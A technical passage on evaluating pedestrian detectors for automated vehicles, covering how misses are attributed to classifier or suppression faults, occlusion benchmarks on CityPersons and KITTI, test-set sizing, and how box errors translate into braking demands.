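Miller and colleagues attribute the first three causes to the classifier. Together, these causes account for 77.5% of Faster R-CNN's misses on COCO and 94% of RetinaNet's. They include suppressed boxes because, in their view, NMS would have kept the correct box if the classifier had scored it highest. Without suppressed boxes, the classifier's share falls to 70.4% for Faster R-CNN and 87.4% for RetinaNet.

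The detector misses about 2% of all objects on COCO (7.1% of the 28.8% missed) and nearly 4% in the dark images because non-max suppression removes a correct box. Using the other miss rate would barely change the COCO figure.

Faster R-CNN fails to propose a region for an object more often than RetinaNet does. For an image of 640 by 480 pixels, it passes only 1,000 proposals to its classifier, whereas RetinaNet classifies all 163,206 of its anchors. RetinaNet's classifier must therefore reject far more background, and in doing so it also rejects more real objects.

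The causes of errors depend strongly on the images. When a humanoid robot filmed objects being turned in front of it, confusion between classes became the main cause. In images from robots exploring underground, the classifier labelled 82.8% to 94.6% of the missed objects as background. On COCO, changing the feature-extraction network made little difference to the causes. A breakdown of errors on COCO is therefore a poor substitute for one on the vehicle's own images.

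#### Where deleted neighbours fall

The category for suppressed correct boxes mixes two faults that need different fixes. Miller and colleagues define it as a correct box suppressed by a badly placed one, meaning a box whose IoU with the missed object is below 0.5. The couple at the crossing doesn't fit this definition because the front person's box, if accurate, has an IoU of about 0.60 with the neighbour's ground-truth box.

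However, the procedure never checks which box did the suppressing, so it still puts the neighbour in this category. As published, it would do so even if the network had never produced a separate box for the neighbour. The front person's own box is enough to satisfy step 2, because it has the right class, a high score and an IoU of 0.60 with the neighbour.

Miller and colleagues don't report how many of the suppressed boxes belonged to neighbours, but the number could be large in crowds. When Huang, Ge and colleagues ran NMS on one perfect box per person in CrowdHuman, it deleted 9% of the boxes at a threshold of 0.5. Step 2 would count all of these misses as classifier errors, although every box had a score of 1 and the classifier wasn't involved.

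The procedure would separate the faults if step 2 ignored boxes that fit another real person better and the software recorded which box suppressed each correct one. If the suppressing box belongs to someone else, the remedy is a different suppression threshold or method. If it is a badly placed box on the same person, the scores need to reflect how well the boxes fit.

In every case where Faster R-CNN's classifier mistook an object for background, the proposal stage had rated the region as a likely object. Miller and colleagues suggest that a region with a high rating but no output box could serve as a warning of a missed object while a car is driving. They did not test how often such warnings would be false alarms.

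### When bad localisation comes from bad scoring

A localisation error looks like a failure of the regressor, but the detector often had a better box and gave it a lower score. Suppose it produces two boxes for the courier, each the same size as his ground-truth box, which is 60 pixels wide:

| Box | Shift | Score | IoU with the courier |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 24 pixels | 0.80 | 0.43 |
| Second | 6 pixels in the same direction | 0.70 | 0.82 |

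The two boxes are 18 pixels apart and have an IoU of 0.54. NMS with a threshold of 0.5 keeps the first and deletes the second. TIDE reports a localisation error, although the regressor had placed the second box well. Miller and colleagues' procedure correctly finds a suppressed box. The output would look the same if the second box had scored 0.2 and the confidence threshold had removed it, but the procedure would then stop at step 3 or 4, depending on whether the box had a high score for another class.

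On COCO, the classifier often causes misses that look like localisation errors. TIDE classifies 41.6% of Faster R-CNN's misses and 39.5% of RetinaNet's as localisation errors, with or without a wrong class, but the regressor caused only 2.5% and 0.1% of all misses, respectively. In RetinaNet, causes outside the classifier account for just 6.0% of all misses, so the classifier must cause at least 85% of the apparent localisation errors. The same calculation gives a minimum of only 46% for Faster R-CNN because it has many more proposal failures, but Miller and colleagues found that the classifier caused most of its apparent localisation errors too.

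Bolya and colleagues found further evidence of this in Mask Scoring R-CNN, which predicts how well each outline fits its object and adjusts the score accordingly. The adjustment reduced the outlines' localisation error from 9.3 to 7.8 points, but classification, background and missed-object errors all rose, so average precision improved by only 0.2 points. Scores that favour well-placed boxes can apparently become worse at separating real objects from background.

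### Tracing errors in transformer detectors

Miller and colleagues leave transformer detectors to future work. The first four steps of their procedure could still be applied to the boxes and scores that the queries produce. But DETR has no region proposals to examine in steps 5 and 6, and NMS can suppress a correct box only if someone adds it to the detector.

The answers would also need to be interpreted differently, because one-to-one training lowers the scores of all but one prediction per object. Park, Sobolewski and Azizan (2024), in *Uncertainty Quantification in Detection Transformers*, found that this main prediction gets a realistic score, while the others still have accurate boxes. When the detector is unsure, the main prediction's score stays low and the other scores may rise slightly. An accurate box with a low score is therefore normal. If a pedestrian is missed, such a box means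 that the detector located the person but no prediction received a high enough score.

The confidence threshold matters a great deal. Park and colleagues found that a threshold of 0.3 picks out the reliable predictions in some of these detectors, but not necessarily in others. Average precision doesn't help in choosing a threshold because it favours keeping every prediction. They propose an error measure that groups predictions by real object and penalises both missed objects and leftover low-scoring predictions.

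One result seems to contradict the finding that scoring causes most misses. In *Enhancing Your Trained DETRs with Box Refinement*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023) corrected either the box or the class of the prediction matched to each real object. For DETR, correcting the boxes added 24.8 points of average precision, while correcting the classes added only 3.7.

But they used COCO's averaged score, which rewards tight boxes. Their actual refinement network, which adjusts only the boxes, raised DETR's average precision by 3.3 points at an IoU of 0.75 and by only 0.9 at 0.5. Refinement would help with partial boxes like the courier's, but the result is weak evidence about why a detector misses someone completely.

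Other studies examine what the network bases its decisions on. *EIVE* (2026) examined DETR boxes that had an IoU above 0.9 but the wrong class. When the query attended more to pillows or wooden boards in the background, the detector tended to label the object a bed. A similar check on misclassified cyclists could show whether the detector relies on the surroundings instead of the rider.

Rathjens, Reyhanian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Transformer-Based Vision Models via Modular Feature Inversion*, trained networks to rebuild the input image from DETR's intermediate results. Objects that DETR didn't report, such as a row of bollards, disappeared from the images rebuilt from later stages. Omitting the bollards wasn't an error, because COCO has no bollard class. But if DETR missed a pedestrian, the same method could help narrow down the stage at which the network lost the information.

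## Testing on partly hidden pedestrians

Both people the car missed at the crossing were partly hidden, the neighbour by their partner and the child by the van. The miss rate that most pedestrian papers quote covers only people who are mostly visible, so it would have excluded both of them. A detector can therefore have a good miss rate and still fail to detect people as hidden as these two.

### How much of a person is visible

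The visible fraction is the area of a tight box around the visible part of a person, divided by the area of the box around the whole body. If the van hides the child's lower half, the visible box is as wide as the whole-body box but half as high, so the visible fraction is 50%. Only a 15-pixel-wide strip of the neighbour's 60-pixel-wide box is visible, so the neighbour's visible fraction is 25%.

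In CityPersons, software fits the visible box to an existing outline of the person. Zhang and colleagues divide the area of this box by the area of the full-body box and call the result the "occlusion ratio", but it measures the visible share. Anyone who writes test software from the paper could therefore swap the lightly and heavily hidden groups.

Bounding boxes can also overstate how much of a pedestrian is visible. If a lamp post covers the middle third of the body, both edges still show, so the visible box is as large as the whole-body box and the visible fraction is 100%. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* avoids this by counting the person's own pixels inside the box. Even a fully visible person scores below 100% by this measure, because a body doesn't fill a rectangle, so its percentages aren't directly comparable with those based on boxes.

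The usual CityPersons test groups include only pedestrians at least 50 pixels tall:

| Group | Visible fraction |
|---|---|
| Reasonable | At least 65% |
| Bare (part of reasonable) | At least 90% |
| Partial (part of reasonable) | 65% to 90% |
| Heavy | Under 65% |

In these images, a person 1.7 metres tall is about 190 pixels high at 22 metres, so 50 pixels corresponds to roughly 84 metres.

The child and the neighbour both belong to the heavy group. *Semantic Head Enhanced Pedestrian Detection in a Crowd* (2019) puts 30% of the 19,654 training pedestrians in this group and about 56% in the reasonable range.

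The names don't have fixed meanings, though. That paper's heavy group leaves out anyone more than 80% hidden, while *Feature Calibration Network for Occluded Pedestrian Detection* (2022) includes everyone more than 35% hidden. *From Handcrafted to Deep Features for Pedestrian Detection* (2020), a survey, marks which definition each result uses. For CrowdHuman, Shao and colleagues use "heavy" for people more than 70% hidden.

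### What hides the person

A detector makes different errors when a pedestrian is hidden by a van than when they are hidden by another pedestrian, so a test should separate the two cases. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* separates them using Cityscapes' pixel labels. It first selects people whose own pixels fill less than 60% of their box. If more than 70% of the box belongs to things such as cars, signs or plants, the person counts as hidden by objects. It identifies people hidden by a crowd by comparing their own pixels with all the pedestrian pixels in the box. A third category covers people hidden by both.

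The crowd rule looks wrong as printed. It selects people whose pixels make up more than half of the pedestrian pixels in their box, whereas the pixels of someone behind a crowd would make up less than half. An assessor who wants to reuse these categories should check the published code first.

A detector cannot be expected to draw a box around a completely hidden pedestrian in a single image, because no part of the person is visible. Counting these pedestrians as misses would only make the results harder to interpret. The vehicle has to deal with them in other ways, such as slowing down beside parked vans. Tests of the whole vehicle should still include them, so that testers can measure how soon a box appears once the person comes into view.

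### Why detectors miss hidden people

The simplest reason is that hidden body parts provide no features. The score falls, and the confidence threshold may then remove a well-placed box.

*Beyond Overall Accuracy* evaluates YOLOv12-S on 194,909 pedestrians in European street images. The detector missed 5.9% of them when every box counted, however low its score, and 31.3% at a confidence threshold of 0.5. Some of the low-scoring boxes probably matched pedestrians by chance, but raising the threshold increased misses more for partly hidden people. At a threshold of 0.25, the miss rate for people with a hidden left ankle was 32.7 points higher than for people with a visible one, and at 0.5 it was 39.1 points higher.

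If the obstacle is another pedestrian, the hidden area also contains misleading features. Three quarters of the hidden pedestrian's box shows the person in front, so the network may treat the two as one person or draw the second box too close to the first. Even if it draws both boxes correctly, NMS may delete one.

The detector also has to estimate where the hidden part of the body ends. *Occlusion for Free* (Onyenweaku, Adele and colleagues, 2026) tested YOLOv8x on KITTI, an older driving dataset with boxes around the whole body. The median box was within 1% of the correct height, even for largely hidden pedestrians. However, 15% of the boxes on largely hidden people were more than 10% too short, compared with 1% for fully visible people. Most of these short boxes had low scores.

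For *The EuroCity Persons Dataset* (2018), annotators, like the detector, had to estimate the full extent of every partly hidden person. A separate team checked their work and could catch careless boxes, but it couldn't see the hidden parts of the body either.

The annotator and the detector can both make reasonable guesses that differ enough to count as an error. Suppose they agree on the top of the child's head and the centre line of the body, and both use the fixed CityPersons ratio of width to height. If the annotator's box is 20% too short and the detector's is 20% too tall, the smaller box lies inside the larger one and their IoU is (0.8 / 1.2)² = 0.44. The evaluation records a miss and a false box. If the errors are 10% instead of 20%, the IoU is 0.67 and the boxes match.

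### Miss rates on the CityPersons groups

*Center and Scale Prediction* (2019) introduced CSP, a detector that predicts the centre and height of each pedestrian. Its log-average miss rate was 11.0% on the reasonable group and 49.3% on the heavy group. *F2DNet* (Khan, Munir and colleagues, 2022) added a small second network that rejects false boxes, and its miss rates on the same groups were 8.7% and 32.6%. *DETR for Crowd Pedestrian Detection* (2020) reports a heavy-group result for a transformer detector, and the *F2DNet* code repository lists results for detectors trained on additional data.

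| Detector | Reasonable | Partial | Heavy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN with repulsion loss (2017) | 13.2% | 16.8% | 56.9% |
| CSP (2019) | 11.0% | 10.4% | 49.3% |
| DETR adapted to crowds (2020) | – | – | 47.7% |
| F2DNet (2022) | 8.7% | – | 32.6% |
| Cascade Mask R-CNN, further training data | 7.5% | – | 28.0% |
| F2DNet, further training data | 7.8% | – | 26.2% |

Miss rates on the heavy group fell a lot in these years, but so did miss rates on the other groups. CSP's miss rate was 4.5 times as high on the heavy group as on the reasonable group. The ratio was 3.7 for F2DNet, and 3.4 when F2DNet was trained on additional data.

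Some of the apparent progress may come from how heavy occlusion is defined. Khan and colleagues define their heavy group as people who are 20% to 65% visible, which leaves out the hardest cases. If CSP's 49.3% includes those cases, the two detectors were tested on different groups of pedestrians.

Image size also affects the results. The table's figures for repulsion loss come from tests on images at their original size. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* lists 10.9% and 52.9% for the same method, probably because the images were enlarged before testing. Zhang and colleagues lowered Faster R-CNN's miss rate on Caltech by 3.7 points just by doubling the image size.

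CSP's miss rate on the whole reasonable group (11.0%) is higher than on either part of it, the bare group (7.3%) and the partial group (10.4%). This would be impossible if the miss rate were simply the share of people missed. It probably happens because evaluators scoring one group ignore boxes that match people outside it, including some that would otherwise count as false. The detector can then use a lower confidence threshold and find more people without exceeding the allowed number of false boxes. So 49.3% doesn't mean that a car with CSP would miss half of all heavily hidden pedestrians. The assessor has to measure that share separately, at the car's own confidence threshold.

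It is unclear how far detectors from 2025 and 2026 have narrowed the gap on these groups, because recent papers often use other measures. In *DensePed-Lite*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared small, fast detectors on CityPersons by recall and average precision, without separating the groups. Recall was 49.6% for the smallest YOLO26 model and 52.9% for their own detector. They shrank the images from 2,048 pixels wide to fit a 640 by 640 input, which reduces a pedestrian 50 pixels tall to about 16. Many of the missed pedestrians may therefore have been too small to detect rather than too hidden.

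The KITTI tests of Onyenweaku and colleagues are more informative about how being hidden affects detection. YOLOv8x missed 27% of largely hidden pedestrians and 3% of fully visible ones, an even larger ratio than on CityPersons. The detector dates from 2023, but it is widely used and the measurement is recent.

### Tests that hide chosen body parts

In ordinary images, partly hidden pedestrians differ from visible ones in distance, pose and surroundings. Onyenweaku and colleagues found that the hidden pedestrians in KITTI were 16.9 metres away on average, compared with 13.2 metres for visible ones. To measure only the effect of being partly hidden, an experimenter can cover part of a visible person and run the detector again.

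Henriksson, Berger and Ursing (2022), in *Understanding the Impact of Edge Cases from Occluded Pedestrians for ML Systems*, did this with a small YOLO model from 2021. They trained three copies on KITTI, one with boxes around the whole body, one with boxes around the upper half and one with boxes around the lower half. Software then pasted either a package over each pedestrian's upper body or a brick wall over everything below the waist. The test set had 314 images with pedestrians. The table gives average precision for pedestrians:

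| Test images | Whole-body model | Upper-half model | Lower-half model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 87.4 | 85.2 | 84.5 |
| Package over the upper body | 79.1 | 58.4 | 78.7 |
| Wall over the lower body | 81.7 | 82.3 | 63.8 |

The package lowered the whole-body model's average confidence from 0.84 to 0.70, while the wall lowered it only to 0.81. Confidence dropped by more than 0.5 or the box disappeared in 8.3% of the images with the package, compared with 1.0% of those with the wall. Henriksson and colleagues conclude that the upper body matters considerably more for detection.

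They also suggest running the half-body models whenever the whole-body model is unsure. With the package in place, the lower-half model was more confident than the whole-body model in 60% of the samples. But they didn't test the combined system, so it is unknown how many false boxes it would produce. Running three networks also takes more computing time than running one.

One set of the study's results looks unreliable. The study reports that the upper-half model scored 76.8 on grey images with a package, far above its 58.4 in colour, even though its average confidence fell from 0.53 to 0.40.

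*Beyond Overall Accuracy* reaches the opposite conclusion about body parts. It compares miss rates when each of 17 joints is hidden and when it is visible, averaged over eight detectors at a confidence threshold of 0.25. Hiding a joint in the lower body raised the miss rate by 21.1 points on average, compared with 12.2 points for the upper body and 4.7 for the head.

The 2025 figures come from a far larger set of real images, but they don't isolate the effect of hiding each joint. Someone with a hidden ankle is often behind a parked car that hides the knees and hips too, so the ankle figure partly measures how much of the person is hidden. An eye counts as hidden whenever the person faces away, and the detectors found people seen from behind more easily than people seen from the front. The low figure for the head is therefore weak evidence of how well the detectors work when an object covers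 someone's face.

A mismatch between training and test boxes probably adds to the effect. Two of the eight detectors were YOLOv12 models trained only on COCO, where a box covers just the visible part of a person, but the test boxes cover the whole body. If a car hides a pedestrian's legs, a box that correctly surrounds the visible half has an IoU of about 0.5 with the whole-body box, so the evaluation may count the pedestrian as missed.

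Consistent with this explanation, further training on CityPersons, which has whole-body boxes, reduced YOLOv12-S's gap for a hidden left ankle from 32.7 to 20.9 points, although the overall miss rate rose from 19.8% to 22.9%. Box conventions can't fully explain the gap, because the detectors trained on whole-body boxes also had one, ranging from 6 points for Cascade R-CNN to 32 for MGAN.

The 2022 experiment controls which part is hidden, but a package and a wall also differ in size, colour and shape. Settling which half matters more would require a test that covers an equal area of the pedestrian with the same object, first at the top and then at the bottom. Until then, a vehicle's test set needs many pedestrians hidden at the top and many hidden at the bottom.

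### Repulsion loss and training on visible parts

Wang and colleagues designed repulsion loss to help detectors find people partly hidden by other people. Ordinary training pulls each predicted box towards its own ground-truth box. Repulsion loss adds a penalty for overlapping a neighbour's ground-truth box, and another for overlapping the boxes predicted for that neighbour.

In the couple, a correct box on the neighbour covers 45 pixels of the other person's 60-pixel width, or 75%. If the box drifts 5 pixels towards that person, it covers 83%, so the penalty rises and training pushes the box back. Even the correct box gets some penalty, because the two people overlap in the image. Too strong a penalty would therefore push correct boxes apart, so the engineer has to balance it against the ordinary position loss.

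With repulsion loss, Wang and colleagues found fewer misses and fewer false boxes caused by neighbours in crowded scenes. Faster R-CNN with repulsion loss had a miss rate of 13.2% on the reasonable group, compared with 15.2% for a plain Faster R-CNN with the same feature network in *Feature Calibration Network for Occluded Pedestrian Detection*. This suggests that repulsion loss lowers the miss rate by about 2 points, although different teams trained the two detectors.

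Repulsion loss does not help detect a child behind a van. Its miss rate on the heavy group was 56.9%, worse than the 50.0% of RetinaNet, which has no special treatment for hidden people. The choice of training examples may explain part of this. *PSC-Net* (2020) points out that papers train on different sets of pedestrians, and many detectors, including the first ones trained on CityPersons, were trained only on people in the reasonable group. These detectors never received a heavily hidden person as a positive example.

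Part-based training uses the annotations of visible parts, so it can help with both vans and crowds. *Mask Guided Attention Network for Occluded Pedestrian Detection* (2019) introduced MGAN, which learns to predict the visible region inside each candidate box, then strengthens the features there and weakens the others. The van in front of the child therefore contributes less to the child's score. Rough masks are enough for this training, so annotators don't need to trace every outline. In the same table by Khan and colleagues, MGAN's miss rate was 10.5% on the reasonable group and 39.4% on the heavy group, compared with 11.0% and 49.3% for CSP.

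*PSC-Net* learns which body parts appear together and how they are arranged. It beat the previous best heavy-group result on the CityPersons test images by 4.0 points, even though it was trained only on people in the reasonable group.

*V2F-Net* (2021) detects the visible part of a pedestrian first and then estimates the whole body from it. On CrowdHuman, this raised average precision from 85.2 to 91.0 and recall from 76.9% to 84.2%, and lowered the log-average miss rate from 47.0% to 42.3%. The 2020 survey also found that methods that used labels for visible parts or heads did better on hidden pedestrians.

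More training data can help as much as changing the network. Training F2DNet on additional datasets cut its miss rate on the heavy group by 6.4 points, from 32.6% to 26.2%, but its miss rate on the reasonable group by only 0.9 points. Engineers who can't change the network can still add training data.

Covering parts of people in the training images takes even less effort, but the gain may not carry over to other roads. Onyenweaku and colleagues found that the method raised average precision on difficult KITTI cases by 4.1 points but didn't improve results on CityPersons.

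### Building a test set with enough hidden people

The number of hidden people in each category matters more than the total number of images. For a miss rate p measured on n people, the 95% margin of error is roughly

± 1.96 × √( p(1 − p) / n )

With a miss rate of 27%, the margin of error is about 9 percentage points for 100 people, 5 for 300 and 3 for 1,000. An assessor who wants to test every combination of four visibility ranges (65–90%, 40–65%, 20–40% and under 20%) and three causes of hiding (objects, people and both), with 300 people per combination, needs 3,600 hidden pedestrians. The CityPersons validation images contain 3,938 people, of whom only about 1,200 are heavily hidden if the proportion is the same as in the training images.

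The partly hidden pedestrians in a test must be different people, because ten successive images of the same child behind a van are not ten independent tests. Onyenweaku and colleagues had 1,941 detections from three trained detectors, but these came from only 682 pedestrians, of whom just 10 were heavily hidden at 5 to 10 metres. They resampled by pedestrian rather than by detection to get realistic margins of error, and vehicle tests should do the same.

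No single source of images is enough:

| Source | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Recordings from the vehicle's own routes | Real people, obstacles and light | Whole-body boxes are estimates, and some combinations are rare |
| Objects pasted into real images | The whole-body box is known, and the tester chooses what to hide | Pasted objects can look artificial |
| Staged scenes, filmed with and without the obstacle | Real images with a known whole-body box | Few people and places |
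| Simulated scenes, rendered with and without the obstacle | Exact visible fraction for any number of people | Artificial people and streets |

Onyenweaku and colleagues used the last method for 3,293 simulated pedestrians. If the miss rates on simulated and real pedestrians differ widely at the same visible fraction, the assessor shouldn't use the simulated results to fill gaps in the real ones.

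The recordings should come from where the vehicle will drive. A detector trained on KITTI scored 88.1 on that dataset but only 44.8 on 350 images from Lagos, while one trained on CityPersons scored 73.6 on the same Lagos images.

Software can speed up the search for hidden people in recordings, which is slow by hand. Onyenweaku and colleagues compare two estimates of a pedestrian's distance, one from the height of the box and one from the nearest surface inside it. For a visible person in one image, the estimates were 10.5 and 10.7 metres. For a hidden person, they were 20.8 and 13.6 metres, because the nearest surface belonged to the obstacle. The method ranked a heavily hidden pedestrian above a fully visible one in 91% of pairs. However, it needs a box, so a test set collected this way would leave out the people the detector missed. A second detector with a very low confidence threshold,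 or a human check of a random sample, can recover some of them.

Video is better than single images for annotation. If the child was visible before walking behind the van, the annotator can take the body height from the earlier image and adjust it for distance. Where this isn't possible, two people should draw the whole-body box independently. If the IoU between their boxes is often below 0.5, it isn't fair to require a higher IoU from the detector, and the assessor should also check whether the detector's box covers the visible part.

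Each partly hidden pedestrian's record should include the full-body box, the visible-part box, what hides the person, which body parts are hidden and the distance. The results should then give the miss rate for each combination at the confidence threshold the vehicle uses, along with the number of different people each rate is based on. They should report people less than 20% visible separately, because leaving them out makes the heavily hidden group look easier to detect than it is.

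## Deciding which box errors endanger someone

A test set with enough hidden pedestrians shows which people a detector misses, but it counts missing a child about to step into the car's lane the same as missing someone walking away on the far pavement. The danger of an error depends on where the person is, how fast the car is going, and what the tracker and planner do with the faulty box.

### What each error does to braking

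Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, translate errors into the braking they cause or make necessary. For a stationary object, their formulas reduce to

a = v² / (2(R − v × t))

where a is the braking needed, v the car's speed, R the distance to the object and t the reaction time of the car's system, which they set at 0.3 seconds. At 30 km/h (8.3 metres per second), a person 20 metres ahead requires gentle braking of 2.0 m/s².

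While the detector misses a person, the car keeps using up the distance it has left to brake. If the first box arrives one second late, the car must brake at 3.8 m/s² to stop in time. If it arrives 1.5 seconds late, the car must brake at 6.9 m/s², which is emergency braking. After two seconds the car can no longer stop in time, because it would have to brake harder than about 10 m/s², the limit even on a dry road. Short gaps in detection do little harm when the tracker is already following a person, since it predicts their position until a new box arrives. The child behind the van has no track yet, so the tracker has nothing to predict from.

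A partial box makes the car brake too gently or too late. For software that locates a person by the lower edge of the box, with the camera h metres above a flat road and the box ending b metres above it, the error follows from

estimated distance = true distance × h / (h − b)

If the camera is 1.5 metres above the ground and the box ends at a person's knees, 0.5 metres up, a person 20 metres away appears to be 30 metres away. The planner then commands a deceleration of 1.3 m/s² instead of 2.0 m/s².

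An error at the side of the box affects when the person seems to enter the lane. The courier's box is 160 pixels high, so if he is 1.7 metres tall, the missing 15 pixels correspond to 16 centimetres. At a walking pace of 1.4 metres per second, he reaches the lane about 0.11 seconds before his box does. At 30 km/h, the car travels about a metre in that time.

A duplicate can start a second track on the same person. If one of the two boxes then disappears for a moment, the tracker may attach the remaining box to the wrong track. If a pedestrian's box is 40 pixels wide and represents 70 centimetres, a duplicate 12 pixels to the side is 21 centimetres away. A track that jumps this far between images 33 milliseconds apart implies a sideways speed of 6.3 metres per second. Trackers smooth out such jumps, but part of the false speed can remain, and a pedestrian standing at the kerb may seem to be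 running into the road.

A ghost detection makes the car brake when no one is there. At 20 metres, the car brakes at 2.0 m/s², as it would for a real person. Braking for half a second slows the car by 1 m/s, and braking for two seconds slows it by 4 m/s, or about 14 km/h. Many trackers report a new object only after several matching boxes, so a ghost in a single image usually has no effect.

### Why driver assistance tolerates fewer ghosts

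In a car with emergency braking assistance, the driver can still brake if the system misses a pedestrian, but needless braking surprises both the driver and the traffic behind. An automated car has no driver to brake when the system misses someone.

A simple calculation indicates how much this changes the best setting. Let p be the probability that a detected object is real, F the harm of braking for nothing and M the harm of not braking for a real person. Braking is the better choice if

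p > F / (F + M)

Suppose that failing to brake for a person is 1,000 times as harmful as braking needlessly. An automated car should then brake whenever the probability that a person is in its path exceeds 0.1%. If an attentive driver would avoid 99% of those collisions anyway, the ratio of harms falls to 10 and the limit rises to 9%. These numbers are invented, and a detector's confidence score is rarely an accurate probability, but the limit should be lower when no driver is there to step in. A confidence threshold that worked well in driver assistance is therefore probably too high for automated driving.

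In driver assistance, ghosts can also be judged against an outside standard. Kaul and colleagues cite a criterion from Euro NCAP, the European safety rating programme for new cars, under which a speed loss of about 3.5 metres per second counts as a false activation of emergency braking. The two-second ghost above would cause a greater speed loss than that.

### Results for visible pedestrians within stopping distance

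Feifel, Franke and colleagues looked for a more relevant test group in *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection*, a workshop paper from 2022. They divide the pedestrians in the CityPersons validation images into five groups:

| Group | People |
|---|---|
| Foreground: clearly visible and at least 190 pixels high | 348 |
| Background: clearly visible but smaller | 1,269 |
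| Hidden by objects | 364 |
| Hidden by other pedestrians | 438 |
| Hidden by both | 130 |

The limit of 190 pixels comes from the distance that an automatic emergency brake needs at 30 km/h:

distance = 2 + 4 + v² / (2 × μ × g) + v × t

The 2 metres are a margin, and the 4 metres are the distance from the rear axle to the front of the car. With a friction coefficient μ of 0.3 (a slippery road) and gravity g of 9.81 m/s², the braking distance is 11.8 metres, rounded up to 12. With a processing time t of 0.4 seconds, the car travels 3.3 metres before it brakes, rounded up to 4. The total is 22 metres, the distance at which an adult is about 190 pixels high in these images.

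The limit needs recalculating for other speeds and for children. At 50 km/h the same formula gives 45 metres, and an adult at that distance is only about 93 pixels high. A child 1.1 metres tall is about 123 pixels high at 22 metres, so the child counts as background until the car is within about 14 metres. An assessor who knows each person's distance should use it instead of the height in pixels.

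The foreground group also leaves out people who are mostly hidden, even if they are close. The neighbour in the couple and the child behind the van would fall into other groups, for which Feifel and colleagues give no miss rates.

#### A different ranking

They trained 44 detectors, 11 with each of four feature networks. The table gives each network's mean log-average miss rate, in per cent. For the last column, the evaluation limits only the number of ghosts per image and ignores false boxes near pedestrians.

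| Feature network | Reasonable group | Background | Foreground | Foreground, only ghosts limited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BGC-HRNet-w32 | 9.1 | 9.0 | 3.8 | 1.6 |
| MDLA-UP-34 | 10.5 | 10.4 | 4.7 | 2.8 |
| CSP-ResNet-50 | 11.0 | 11.2 | 5.2 | 2.2 |
| FPN-ResNet-50 | 11.6 | 12.4 | 4.5 | 1.9 |

On the "reasonable" group, the usual benchmark, MDLA-UP-34 ranks second and FPN-ResNet-50 last. They swap places for nearby pedestrians when only ghost detections are limited. The benchmark ranking matches the ranking for background pedestrians because most people in the reasonable group are far away, so a team that picks its detector by the benchmark is mostly selecting for performance on distant pedestrians.

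The differences are small, though. With 348 people, the 1.2 points between the best and worst networks in the last column amount to about four people. The ranges for the top two networks, 1.2 to 2.0 and 1.2 to 2.5, overlap, so the results don't show which is better.

#### The setting with the fewest nearby misses

Feifel and colleagues then looked for the highest confidence threshold that minimized each detector's missed foreground pedestrians. At that threshold, 37 of the 44 detectors missed no one. The other seven each missed one of the 348 people even at a threshold of 0.01. A low score is unlikely to explain those misses, so either the network produced no fitting box or NMS, with a suppression threshold of 0.5, deleted it.

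The matching rule makes the foreground results look slightly better than they are. A foreground pedestrian counts as found if any box has an IoU above 0.5 with them, even if that box fits a hidden neighbour better, so one box can count for two people.

Finding everyone nearby means accepting some ghosts. The best of the 44 detectors still produced 0.48 ghosts per image at its chosen threshold, or about 14 per second for a camera that takes 30 images a second. A tracker would discard those that appear in only one image. Whether the rest are tolerable depends on how long they last and whether they lie in the car's path, and neither can be judged from single images.

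The number of ghosts at this setting was unrelated to the benchmark score. The detector with the best score, 8.8%, needed a threshold of 0.08 to find as many foreground pedestrians as it could, while one with FPN-ResNet-50 needed 0.24. Engineers therefore have to set the threshold separately for every trained detector, even when two differ only in their random starting values.

### Do duplicates matter less than ghosts?

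Feifel and colleagues argue that several boxes on one pedestrian disturb an automated car less than boxes scattered at random. Their ghost-based miss rate depends on this claim, which they didn't test with a tracker or a planner.

The claim is plausible for duplicates that fit the object well. The controller of Pham Cong and colleagues, for example, responds only to the object that requires the most braking. With such a controller, a second box at the same distance as the first does not change the braking, but a ghost on an empty road makes the car brake.

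However, the claim also has to cover every other false box that they don't classify as a ghost. They sort false boxes by these rules:

| Type | Rule |
|---|---|
| Scale error | The centre of the box is off by at most 20% of the pedestrian's width and height |
| Localisation error | Not a scale error, but the IoU with a pedestrian is at least 0.25 |
| Ghost detection | Any other false box |

A scale error can be any size. Suppose a pedestrian is 40 metres away and a false box has the same centre but is twice as tall. Software that estimates distance from height puts the pedestrian at 20 metres, so at 30 km/h the car brakes at 2.0 m/s² instead of 0.9. A ghost at 20 metres would cause as much needless braking. Conversely, a small box around a pedestrian's head counts as a ghost.

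The evidence is also weak for swapped identities, because they occur only across several images and all of these tests used single images. The effort measures of Kaul and colleagues can't settle the question either. They match each real object to at most one box and count any further box as false, so they attribute all the braking for a duplicate to the error, even though the real person requires that braking anyway.

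A direct test would run the same tracker and planner on recorded drives three times, once unchanged, once with added duplicates, and once with the same number of ghosts lasting just as long. It would then compare how much speed the vehicle lost in each run and how close it came to a real person. Until someone does this for the vehicle in question, an assessor should accept the claim only for duplicates that closely match the correct box in size and position.

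### What zero misses among 348 people proves

A detector that finds all 348 nearby pedestrians can still have a true miss rate well above zero. If it misses each person independently with probability p, the chance of no misses is (1 − p)³⁴⁸. The largest p that still gives this result at least 5% of the time is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/348) ≈ 0.0086

With 95% confidence, the true miss rate is therefore below about 0.9%, or one nearby pedestrian in 116. For the seven detectors that each missed one person, the same method gives a limit of about 1.4%.

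| Limit to demonstrate (95% confidence) | People needed, with no misses |
|---|---|
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

Even the 0.9% is too favourable to these detectors, because Feifel and colleagues chose each confidence threshold after looking at the same 348 people. A fair test would need new people and a threshold fixed in advance. Pedestrians in one image also share light and surroundings, so they provide less evidence than the same number from separate scenes.

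Pooling the results of the 44 detectors doesn't help. The seven misses are 0.05% of the 44 × 348 = 15,312 checks, but that percentage is misleading as a miss rate because the checks cover the same 348 people 44 times.

### Why miss rates of successive images don't multiply

A car gets many chances to detect a pedestrian, but successive images are not independent attempts. If they were, a detector that misses 10% of pedestrians in each image would miss a given pedestrian in ten successive images with a probability of 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion.

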